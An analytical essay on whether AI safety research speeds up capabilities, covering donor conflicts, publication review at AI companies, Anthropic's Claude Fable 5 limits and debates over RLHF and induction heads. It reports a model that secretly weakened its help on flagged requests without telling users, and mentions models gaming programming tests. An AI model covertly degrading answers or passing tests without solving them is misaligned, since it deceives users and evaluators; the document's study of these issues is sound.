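### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Some of the largest donors to AI safety have also invested in AI companies. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, both took part in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent AI founders could easily raise the money elsewhere, and that the amount he gives depends on his wealth.

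It's hard to predict how such a stake would affect a verdict on the invented proposal. A published 5% saving would help every developer and give none an edge, so an investor in just one might prefer the result to stay private. An investor in many AI companies might welcome cheaper training. Sympathy for a company may matter more than money, because someone who has backed its safety strategy may be too easily persuaded that the research it favours is harmless. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to debates about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly because he feared it would bias his thinking.

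The National Science Foundation's programme had clear safeguards against donor influence on individual awards. Employees of the donors, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, could not take part in proposals, even as unpaid collaborators. The donors could observe the review and read unattributed reviews and panel summaries, but the agency ran the process and made the decisions. The donors had more opportunity to influence the call for proposals, which the agency announced after a year of negotiation and described as building on the three organisations' joint goals.

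Coefficient Giving's forecasting call had no such division of labour, because the team that ran it also evaluated the submissions. A funder in that position could ask a panel with no ties to its donors for a separate opinion on proposals with a possible side effect. The panel would still need someone who knows what frontier developers already use, and many people with that knowledge own shares in those companies.

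## Review inside AI companies

Most people who know which methods frontier developers already use are employed by one of them. If the group behind the hypothetical interpretability paper had worked at such a company instead of a university, it would have needed permission to post its preprint. The colleagues deciding whether to grant it could have looked up much of what other judges have to guess.

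### What internal reviewers can find out

An internal reviewer could search the company's code for the method, ask an engineer who once tried something similar, and order a test at larger scale. A test using 1% of the computing in a $100 million training run would cost $1 million. That is more than three times the university group's $300,000 grant, but a frontier developer could easily afford it.

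Such a test would give strong evidence about whether the saving holds at frontier scale. It is harder to settle whether developers already have the method, because the reviewer can answer that only for her own company. She may learn something about rivals from colleagues who used to work for them. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by the data company Zeki, which found that of the researchers and engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. They presumably remember which methods DeepMind used, though they may have promised not to disclose them.

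The same private knowledge can lead an insider and an outsider to opposite conclusions about a paper. An outsider who learned that a leading developer already used its method would worry less about publication. A reviewer at that developer has a reason to stop publication, because her employer would learn nothing from it and every rival might save 5%.

### How a paper gets through review

Google's process in 2020 is the best documented, because employees described it to the Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin and showed them internal correspondence. Dave and Dastin reported that December that Google's standard review checked papers for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. In about June 2020 the company added a "sensitive topics" review, in which it asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on certain subjects. Managers could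 still intervene shortly before publication.

The list of sensitive topics had dozens of entries, including China, the oil industry, religion, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. None of the topics Dave and Dastin name concerns capability gains. The reviewers were looking for legal, political and reputational trouble, and a paper on cheaper training would not obviously have caused any.

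The documented interventions mostly changed what papers said about Google's products. A senior manager told the authors working on a paper about recommendation systems, like the one on YouTube, to "take great care to strike a positive tone" but not to hide from real challenges. The draft warned that such systems can promote disinformation. The published version instead says that they can promote accurate information, and it omits every reference to Google products. Another paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training data. Its authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails, and the authors removed a discussion of the legal risks. Google still published the technical finding, which is the part another developer could use.

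By 2025 commercial secrecy had become more prominent. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of a Financial Times report, for which the newspaper spoke to seven current and former research scientists at Google DeepMind. DeepMind had introduced tougher vetting, and researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper deserved publication. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made its Gemini models look worse than others. One current researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. According to Nolan, DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute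 to research elsewhere.

Unlike a conference, an AI company can embargo a paper. If each of DeepMind's rivals started one $100 million training run every six months, delaying the invented paper by six months would deny each of them one saving of $5 million. Because the paper would still be published, a mistaken embargo does less harm than a mistaken refusal. But if the paper does advance capabilities, the embargo only delays that effect by six months.

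Anthropic divides its research into capabilities work, which it generally doesn't publish, and two kinds of alignment work, which it generally does. When a reader asked in 2023 whether some alignment work was also too useful to competitors to publish, an Anthropic researcher replied that the company treats no area as automatically safe. He said it weighs each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of accelerating capabilities and sends difficult cases to a formal review for hazardous information. He declined to discuss the criteria in detail because he thought doing so would be irresponsible.

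His reason is plausible, since a precise list of what Anthropic considers too dangerous to publish would tell competitors where to look. But withholding the details leaves outsiders unable to tell who decides, how many papers the review has stopped or whether the invented paper would pass. Anthropic discloses more about how it assesses a new model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a process in which subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination about risk. The company could describe its review of papers this way without revealing any method.

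| Company | Who takes part | Known grounds for concern | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2020 | Legal, policy and public relations staff, and managers | Trade secrets, law, politics and reputation | Changes to tone and content |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Several staff whom the authors must convince | Use by competitors, and unfavourable comparisons | Six-month embargo, or no publication |
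| Anthropic, 2023 | A formal review in difficult cases | Acceleration of capabilities, weighed against safety benefit | Not disclosed |

### Competitive reasons that look like caution

A company that withholds the invented paper to keep a 5% advantage acts the same way as one that withholds it to avoid speeding up AI. It can honestly say it wants to avoid speeding up AI even if the advantage alone would have been enough reason to withhold the paper. Outsiders can learn more about a company's motives from papers where the two motives lead to different decisions.

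One such paper would describe how to stop a model from cheating on programming tasks by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. A developer concerned only with safety would want every competitor to use the method, but one concerned with sales might keep it secret, because customers prefer a model that doesn't cheat. Papers that embarrass the company are another example. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports, citing the Financial Times, that DeepMind held back work that showed weaker performance by Google's models and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Neither would obviously help anyone train a more capable model, so concern about capability side effects is unlikely to be why DeepMind held them back.

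OpenAI faces a similar allegation about its economic research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a WIRED report that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over this. One of them, the data scientist Tom Cunningham, wrote in an internal message that the economic research team was more or less working as OpenAI's advocacy arm. The team's head, Aaron Chatterji, reports to the executive in charge of global affairs. The team recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

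These are accusations from people who left in a dispute, and a company may have ordinary reasons for not publishing an economic estimate, such as doubts about the data. If the accusations are accurate, though, the review process extended to results that contain no training method. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, gave a milder account when he left. He said OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its outputs from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him.

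Suppose a company's staff write 100 safety papers, 10 of which have a notable side effect on capabilities. The company withholds 9 of these 10, and it withholds 18 of the other 90 for commercial reasons. If it describes all 27 decisions as caution, a withheld paper has only a 9/27, or 33%, chance of having a notable side effect. A published paper has a 1/73 chance, or about 1.4%. Withholding papers for commercial reasons therefore adds many false alarms but few misses, and the company's decision to publish remains good evidence that a paper is harmless. That evidence is weaker if the company also gains from publishing.

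### Publishing for recruitment and reputation

Many researchers want to publish, and a company that prevents them may lose them to another that doesn't. According to Zeki, DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East was 49% in 2022–23, but only 18.6% three years later. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people worldwide for every one who left. In the third quarter of 2026, it hired about 2. Zeki's researchers suggest that DeepMind's stricter publication rules may have weakened one of its main attractions for researchers.

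The figures can't show how much the rules contributed. Zeki relied on public information about people's jobs, and staff whom Nolan interviewed also mentioned large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies go public. Still, a manager who believes strict review drives researchers away has a reason to relax it.

Safety papers can be particularly good for a company's reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. He also wants other companies to adopt the safety innovations Anthropic publishes. If this works as he describes, publication makes the whole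 industry safer. But it also gives Anthropic's reviewers a reason to be lenient with a safety paper that advances capabilities, since the company gets credit for the safety work.

The company would be tempted to publish the invented paper. Its 5% saving is much smaller than the 1.2-fold improvements that Amodei has described as small and frequent, so publishing would give away little, and the readable units would impress people the company wants to hire. It would be far more likely to keep a paper with a twofold saving private. In these two cases, a company that cared only about profit would decide much as a cautious one would, because large capability gains are also commercially valuable. The two would decide differently about papers whose side effects are indirect, like the one on induction heads that inspired H3. The profit-driven company would see no product to protect and would welcome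 the publicity.

Formal review may matter less than what a company rewards. An OpenAI researcher who works on existential risk said in an online discussion that the company publishes most of its research on the subject, and that he had never met resistance when publishing his own. He thought there was little such research to publish because OpenAI gives more credit for improving products than for writing papers. A former colleague reported meeting resistance on several projects. The researcher agreed that he had probably been lucky, and added that he was unusually willing to ignore incentives, even though this hurt his chances of promotion and lost him some respect.

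He also said that OpenAI encourages safety work that is useful for capabilities, and that colleagues were generally confused when he suggested that safety work should avoid advancing them. This is one employee's impression, but it concerns the judgement that internal reviewers would have to make. If most reviewers see a 5% saving as an extra achievement, they won't think to flag it as a risk. They might keep the paper from rivals as a trade secret without anyone considering whether faster progress was desirable.

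### What happens to a withheld result

A company that withholds a paper can still use the method it describes. Suppose five developers each spend $100 million on training and could all use a method that cuts this cost by 5%. Publishing the method would save them $25 million in total, but if the company that discovered it kept it secret, the saving would be only that company's $5 million. Secrecy would therefore prevent four-fifths of the direct effect on AI development and give the company an advantage over its rivals.

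Keeping a discovery inside the company could be safer than publishing it if the company is more careful than its competitors. But each company can easily believe that it is more careful, and a reviewer who doubted this would probably have chosen another employer. The company's lead may also push competitors to move faster.

The scale test creates a similar problem. A reviewer who orders one to find out whether the saving is dangerous to publish will also find out whether her own company should adopt it. If the method works, a developer that tests it secretly has advanced its own capabilities, even if its reviewers then do their job perfectly.

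A company could also restrict its own use of its models. By early 2022 Anthropic had trained its first Claude model, which it chose to use for safety research before offering it to the public. It began deploying Claude only when the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. According to the Russian technology site the-geek.ru, Anthropic introduced a trial rule in November 2026 that bars its staff from using a new frontier model for research aimed at building more powerful ones during the first 14 days after training, with an exemption for safety research.

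The exemption requires Anthropic to decide which of its own projects count as safety research. A team making a model's units readable would probably qualify, and could then use the new model to develop a method that cuts training costs by 5%. Teams would also be most tempted to describe a project as safety research during those 14 days, when doing so would give them early access to the company's best tool. But unlike a publication review, which limits only what the company tells others, the rule does at least limit what the company does with a capability.

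### Whether a safety team can be independent

One possible answer to these conflicts is to let a company's safety researchers decide. They understand the methods, have access to private knowledge and often joined because they worry about AI. People have argued for years about whether that is enough.

Critics of Anthropic have focused on its interpretability team. They say an organisation's overall behaviour is usually a better guide to what a team will do than the team's stated aims. In their view, researchers want to produce work that excites the people around them, and at a company that builds AI, those people are often excited by better AI. This argument doesn't depend on executives ordering researchers to find capability gains. Defenders reply that the team probably has almost complete freedom to choose its research, and would be delighted to make neural networks much better understood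 without making them more capable. On this view, the company influences the results mainly through hiring and its general culture.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A culture that rewards capability gains could bias a reviewer who has never received an improper instruction, which is consistent with the defenders' account. A team could also be free to choose its research topics and still need a product manager's consent to post a paper. If the team did control its own publications, its reviewers would be as attached to the work as any other authors.

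Events at Google in 2020 showed how little authority such a team may have. Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. Gebru says that Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper on the harms of AI that mimics speech, while Google says that it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then a senior vice president, said that the paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing efforts to address them. Dave and Dastin could not establish whether it had gone through the sensitive topics review. Mitchell said of the wider policy that stopping expert researchers from publishing for reasons unrelated to good peer review was a serious problem of censorship. A review that can overrule experts on harms could also overrule their judgment of whether a paper advances capabilities.

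Owning company shares probably influences a reviewer's verdict on any single paper less than people assume. If she owns $2 million of shares in a company worth $1 trillion, and the company's value rises by the $5 million it saves on a training run, her shares gain $10. Her salary, her friendships at work and her belief in the company's mission are more likely to affect her, and they would remain if she sold the shares.

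A company could make its safety staff more independent by giving them a veto that no product executive can overturn and by recording each decision with its reasons. The record would let someone check later whether the papers the staff blocked had anything in common besides commercial value. That person would need to be someone outside the company with access to its private material, such as an external auditor.

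### Judging other people's research

In June 2026 Anthropic began applying this kind of judgement to people outside the company. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. Fable 5 had safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for requests that Anthropic classed as "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the largest language models. Anthropic's examples were building pretraining software, spreading training across many machines and designing AI chips.

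When the other safeguards detected a request, the user saw a notice and got an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Under the safeguard on frontier development, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would reduce the quality of its help without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimate that the affected traffic came from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

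Anthropic explained in the system card that it was worried about helping other developers build powerful systems with the same risks as its own but without comparable safeguards, although it was uncertain how serious this danger was. Its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models. It argued that enforcing the ban technically would avoid helping those most willing to break the rules.

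Researchers protested within hours, and on 10 June Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, and users would see a notice. Customers who reach the model through their own software would get a refusal with a reason, unless they had arranged for another model to answer. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the limits at first. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to build because users can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said that it could target invisible ones more narrowly, and so release the model quickly with very few false alarms. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new system.

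Even a small error rate could make most of the flags wrong. At the original estimate, Anthropic would flag 300 of every million requests. Suppose all 300 really concern frontier development, and the visible version also flags one in a thousand of the rest. That would add about 1,000 false alarms, making roughly 77% of the flagged requests harmless. Safeguards on other subjects did misfire. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that its writer set off a downgrade by asking "What is protein?", though the question worked normally a day or so later.

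A false alarm is annoying when the user is told about it, but it can damage research when the user isn't. Suppose the university group had asked Fable 5 to help tune the ordinary model it compares with its readable one, and the safeguard had mistaken this for frontier development. With poor advice, the group might have tuned the baseline badly and reported a 5% saving that didn't exist. If it had been notified, the group would at least have known to get help elsewhere.

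The system also had much less information than any of the other judges, because it worked from requests for help instead of a whole paper or proposal. A request for training code may look the same whether it comes from a student with a $1,000 budget or a company with $100 million. Anthropic said that its classifiers were narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. Fable 5's first place on FrontierSWE, a set of 17 long engineering problems that includes designing new optimizers, gives this claim some support. However, Anthropic doesn't give the result for each problem, and the model could have ranked first overall even if it helped poorly on one or two.

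### The objections to the Fable 5 limits

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who develops openly available language models, complained that he could no longer trust the model in his own field, since it might be giving him worse answers without notice. He also objected that Anthropic had handled this risk differently from cybersecurity and biology, which made the measure look more like a way to protect its lead than a safety policy. After the change, he praised the company for acting quickly but said it had not fully restored trust.

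Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, raised a different objection, which visibility did not address. As Goldman reports, he pointed out that Anthropic was allowing itself to use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried. He said the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the secrecy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect told WIRED that Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research, according to Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*.

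Howard's description of Anthropic's own position was accurate. According to the system card, Anthropic used Mythos 5 extensively inside the company before release, including to investigate a new way to steer a model's behaviour. The company's later rule partly addresses his criticism, but it expires after 14 days, while the limits on customers had no stated end.

Anthropic also had defenders. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz wrote that the company had fully legitimate reasons for not wanting others to develop frontier models with its product, and that mixing competitive and safety motives would not make those reasons less legitimate. He considered the secrecy a serious mistake, since corrected. But a business decision can be legitimate without being an accurate judgement about side effects. Anthropic itself calls the limits "competitive use safeguards" in one heading of the system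 card. As described, the limits depend on what a customer asks for, not on how careful the customer is, although Anthropic's stated worry was about developers without adequate safeguards.

### Effects on safety researchers

The most direct evidence on safety research comes from a test in which Anthropic asked its own models for coding help with a clear safety purpose. Mythos 5 refused less often than any other model the company had tested. Fable 5 refused slightly more often than Mythos 5, but less often than all the older models. So the safeguards don't seem to have caused many outright refusals of work that was obviously about safety.

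The test is weaker evidence about the invisible limits, because it counted refusals and would have missed a deliberately weakened answer. Anthropic lists several changes to the system card after it made the limits visible, but does not list a repeat of this test. The test requests also had a clear safety purpose, which makes them easier to recognise than most of what the invented group would ask. The group's requests to fix a training script or tune a baseline would look like ordinary work on language models.

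Some safety research also depends on knowing how capable a model is. Mint's *Anthropic's new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* reports that critics said hidden limits would make it harder to evaluate the model or trust the results. An evaluator testing whether Fable 5 could speed up AI research might have measured the safeguard's effect and concluded that the model was less dangerous than it was. The visible version of the safeguard removes most of this problem because the evaluator can see which answers came from Opus 4.8, but she still can't measure what Fable 5 would have done.

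Researchers had little time to find out how the new version affected them. Sherwood News reports that within days of the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models on national security grounds. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

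## How informed judges disagreed over RLHF and interpretability

People who judge whether safety research will advance capabilities seldom learn whether they were right. A partial check is now possible for two lines of safety research, RLHF and Anthropic's work on induction heads. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and the induction heads work inspired the H3 architecture. Well-informed people argued publicly about both, mostly in early 2023, and some of the consequences they argued about are now visible.

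### Christiano's verdict on his own work

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published about two months after ChatGPT, Christiano (2023) defended his part in developing the method. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He thought this probably put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, though not the top ten.

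Christiano gave three reasons for such a low figure. First, imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well, so RLHF did little for revenue at the time. Second, as RLHF became more valuable, somebody else became more certain to develop it. Third, safety researchers are a small part of the field, aren't trying to speed it up, and work where each extra person adds less than the last. The first reason is a factual claim that an experiment could test. The second is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. The third is a general expectation, which he said the details of a particular case could overturn.

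He also doubted that delay was worth much. He argued that if safety researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI systems for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed their mistake.

Christiano knew the project's history better than almost anyone, having led OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). But he had left the company at the start of 2021, and his inside knowledge was out of date when he discussed ChatGPT two years later. He could only say which team he thought had built it. He no longer had an employer with a stake in the verdict, but he was judging several years of his own career and was as open to motivated reasoning as any author.

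### How much of ChatGPT was RLHF

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic thought Christiano's estimate far too low. The critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved, and that ChatGPT went viral mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try.

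Part of this disagreement disappeared when they compared definitions. The critic was counting all spending on AI, including spending inside companies like Google, and put the 2023 total at $200–500 billion. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT had raised that total by 2–5%. He then estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the critic expected the new money to go more directly into building advanced AI than most investment does. The critic also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or four to eight weeks.

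A comparison of two OpenAI models seemed to offer evidence about imitation learning. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and had trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano considered the improvement modest. But commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the training data or used other new methods, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

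The other comparison was with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its behaviour as evidence that imitation learning could not produce a viable product. Another participant replied that Microsoft seemed to have trained it poorly, because it repeated itself more than older models that also lacked RLHF. Both sides were relying on an outsider's guess about Microsoft's methods. An engineer who had worked on the chatbot could easily have corrected the guess, but would still have found it hard to tell whether the method or the data was at fault.

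The argument about what would have happened otherwise was harder to resolve. Christiano said that John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist at OpenAI, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. The critic answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have held back if someone had convinced him that RLHF would remove an obstacle to commercial use. In effect, Christiano was imagining a world without his own contribution, and the critic one in which safety researchers in general had stayed away. RLHF could have arrived much later in the critic's scenario even if not in Christiano's.

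Another commenter objected that if others would have done the work anyway, its safety benefit must also have been close to zero. Christiano replied that the main effect of most research is to get something done sooner or in a different way. That is reasonable, but it applies equally to the harm the work may have done by advancing capabilities.

Christiano admitted one large mistake. He had expected some of the safety techniques meant to follow RLHF, such as having AI systems debate each other, to start working on models about 100 times smaller than they turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have let others develop RLHF and spent the time on methods suited to small models. In hindsight, he would lower his estimate of how much the early work on RLHF benefited safety research, but his estimate of the speed-up is unchanged.

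### Objections from outside OpenAI

*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a post with at least one writer from the alignment start-up Conjecture, disputed the assumption that others would soon have done the same work. It argued that a field finds every good idea quickly only under heavy competition, and that before ChatGPT there were few researchers at the cutting edge and little market pressure on them. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning. A small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew about the technique a few years before most others did. Developers then trained models to use it, which made the models considerably more capable.

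The example shows that a valuable idea can go unused, but not that RLHF would have gone unused. The writers offered no inside information about OpenAI's plans, and they conceded that an idea as obvious as RLHF might have emerged eventually.

They also argued that small early gains compound into large ones. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind asked them to write down the equations. Suppose capability C grows in proportion to itself, so that

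dC/dt = kC,

and a discovery suddenly raises C by a fraction ε. Every later level of capability then arrives earlier by

ln(1 + ε)/k.

If capability doubles every year, a 5% gain brings everything forward by about 26 days, the time the rest of the field would have taken to make the same gain, whether it comes early or late. As the commenter pointed out, the writers' graph made compounding look more dramatic because its "small" increase was equal to a third to a half of the time remaining before catastrophe.

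Early gains do matter more if growth is faster than exponential. With dC/dt = kC², the time saved is ε/((1 + ε)kC), which is larger when C is small. So the writers could be right, but they would need evidence that AI progress follows such a curve. They replied that their graph was only meant to illustrate the idea, and that nobody understands progress well enough to build a good model.

Each side suspected the other's incentives. The writers said that people gain money and prestige by arguing for advancing capabilities, so such arguments should meet a much higher standard of evidence. The DeepMind commenter said that many alignment researchers feel the opposite pressure, from their own discomfort at contributing to the problem and from a community that gives status for safety work. The writers belonged to that community too, and could gain standing in it by being strict. Their demand for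 overwhelming evidence is a proposal about who should bear the burden of proof, so no fact about RLHF could prove it right or wrong.

### A prediction made before ChatGPT

In 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, Hendrycks and Mazeika had relied only on published papers to warn that training on people's preferences can predictably make a model more capable. They did not estimate whether anyone else would have developed the method, so Christiano could accept their claim and still believe that his own work had made little difference.

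ChatGPT's success fits their prediction but doesn't confirm it, because a product can succeed by being easy to use. They were also promoting an alternative, which was to model lasting human values, including goods such as knowledge and friendship, and Hendrycks had led the work that produced the ETHICS benchmark. But in Ren and colleagues' results, ETHICS correlated with general capabilities about as strongly as MT-Bench did. This is some evidence that moral knowledge is no easier to separate from general capability than the ability to give answers people prefer.

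### From induction heads to hybrid models

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presented evidence that induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, contribute heavily to in-context learning in general, including in large models. The designers of H3 used that finding to work out what their own type of model lacked.

H3's designers were working on state space models, which read a text while updating a fixed-size summary. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. H3's computation grows in proportion to n log n for a text of n tokens, so doubling the length only slightly more than doubles the computation. But earlier state space models were poor at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) tested them on small artificial tasks modelled on what induction heads do, such as recalling which token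 had followed a marker earlier in the text. The older models did badly, and the team designed H3 to pass these tests.

H3 came within 0.4 points of a Transformer on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the Transformer by one point. The largest hybrid had 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) built on H3 and took inspiration from the induction-heads paper, but used no attention. It reported matching a Transformer's quality with 20% less training compute, four times the saving in the invented interpretability paper.

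Neither architecture replaced the Transformer, which Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) still called the dominant architecture for language processing in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. The wider family has done better. Tri Dao, one of H3's designers, later co-designed Mamba, a 2023 state space model whose basic block adapts H3's. Developers then combined Mamba with attention in models such as Zamba, Samba and Falcon-H1, all cited in the survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) cites a more recent one, Olmo Hybrid.

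Hybrids exist because the two mechanisms remember differently. *Priming* (2026) describes attention as an exact memory of every token, at a cost that grows with the text. A state space model has to compress. In the simplest version, linear attention, the model keeps a matrix S and adds to it at each token:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ,

where the vector vₜ holds the token's content and kₜ acts as a label for finding it again. S never gets bigger, so the labels in a long text start to interfere with one another and exact recall suffers. Hybrid designers therefore keep full attention in some layers to look things up and use cheaper layers elsewhere, as *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains. Deciding which layers to keep is a hard problem in itself, since there are about 10.5 million ways to choose 8 layers out of 32.

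These developments partly change the verdicts from 2023. The prediction in the forum post on H3, that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art, has held so far for pure versions. The hybrids are a possible counterexample to the commenter's claim that no such advance had persisted with scale. It is unknown how widely frontier models use hybrids, because several leading developers don't describe their architectures.

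It is also unclear how much the induction-heads paper contributed. Research on state space models was well under way before it appeared, and H3's designers would probably have noticed the problem with recall eventually. Papers on hybrid models, including *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), still cite Anthropic's work, but a citation doesn't show that they depended on it.

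### Whether to publish interpretability research

Two alignment researchers, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, wrote a post on whether to publish this kind of research, partly in response to concern on social media about H3. They concluded that there is no general answer, but recommended that researchers first show work with high capability potential to a few trusted people and publish work with low potential widely. In their view, basic insights into how networks function carry the most risk, detection tools carry less, and another example of a known mechanism carries very little.

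Hobbhahn and Chan distinguished three ways interpretability research might advance capabilities as a side effect. An attempt to make a network interpretable might directly make it more capable, an insight might inspire capabilities research, or a tool might help engineers test their ideas faster. They knew of no case of the first, so the invented paper would have been the first example. They knew of two cases of the second, both involving the induction-heads paper. They also warned that a few findings probably account for most of the impact, so a researcher who has published several minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

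Some participants saw almost no side effect on capabilities. A contributor who gave only his first name, Richard, supported publishing almost all such work. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, thought the field had done little for capabilities or alignment so far because it wasn't yet very good. He would ask whether a result directly helps a capabilities researcher, but thought tracking indirect effects was hopeless. A commenter on the post argued that improving training is hard even for the many people who try, so researchers with other aims are unlikely to do it by accident.

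Others thought the side effect was already visible. James Payor admired Anthropic's research on the inner workings of Transformers but thought publishing it was probably harmful, and cited Hyena as something it had inspired. Another critic argued that engineers learn a lot from the writing of Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, and proposed surveying them about what to read to get better at their job. The critic would bet on at least one of Olah's pieces making the top ten only at odds of 2 to 1, which implies a probability of about a third. A sceptic put the odds at 4 to 1 against, or one in five. Their estimates were fairly close, and a survey could have shown who was right.

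Commenters discussing H3 also disagreed about whether a dual-use finding helps capabilities or alignment more. One argued that it will mostly serve capabilities, because that work is easier and more people do it. Another replied that if there are already many easy ways to improve capabilities, one more may add very little, whereas a single workable approach to a hard alignment problem could add a great deal.

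Others were not reassured by the lack of side effects so far. Lucius, another contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, believed that safety requires enough understanding to write a model as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that such understanding would probably bring large capability gains. A commenter with a similar view said that people would often know which kind of progress an insight served only years after its publication, once the field had worked out all its uses.

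The history of H3 supports that commenter, since a judge in 2023 could not have seen the hybrids of 2026. Newer results are also hard to judge. Muşat and colleagues showed that in a simplified Transformer, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the length of the text, so halving the length would make the head form in about a quarter of the time. This might be useful to someone planning a large training run, or it might be a quirk of a tiny model, and a judge can't determine which from the paper.

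### Does honesty research have a side effect?

In another online discussion, two researchers agreed on most of the relevant facts but reached opposite conclusions. One, who defined general capabilities with the same list of goals as the x-risk sheet, held that research on honesty had so far produced no capability side effects. The other, who had done early work on learning from human feedback, disagreed strongly, because confidently stated falsehoods are a major obstacle to selling AI systems.

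The defender of honesty research separated three things that people call truthfulness: accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (expressing the right amount of confidence) and honesty (reporting what one believes). The defender counted only accuracy as a general capability, and accepted that a method that made a product more valuable might still hasten AI development, but by much less than direct work on capabilities. The defender also argued that anyone who counted any commercial benefit against a safety method would have to condemn even public discussion of AI risk, since that attracts investment too.

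Both researchers would be right in the following case. A model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and bluffs on the other 20. After honesty training, it gets the same 80 right and says it doesn't know the rest. Its accuracy is still 80%, so the two-step test finds no side effect. But a bank that would never have used the model before the training might well buy it afterward, and the developer could spend the revenue on a bigger model.

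They also disagreed about how to decide. The RLHF researcher wanted to score research as

safety progress − X × acceleration,

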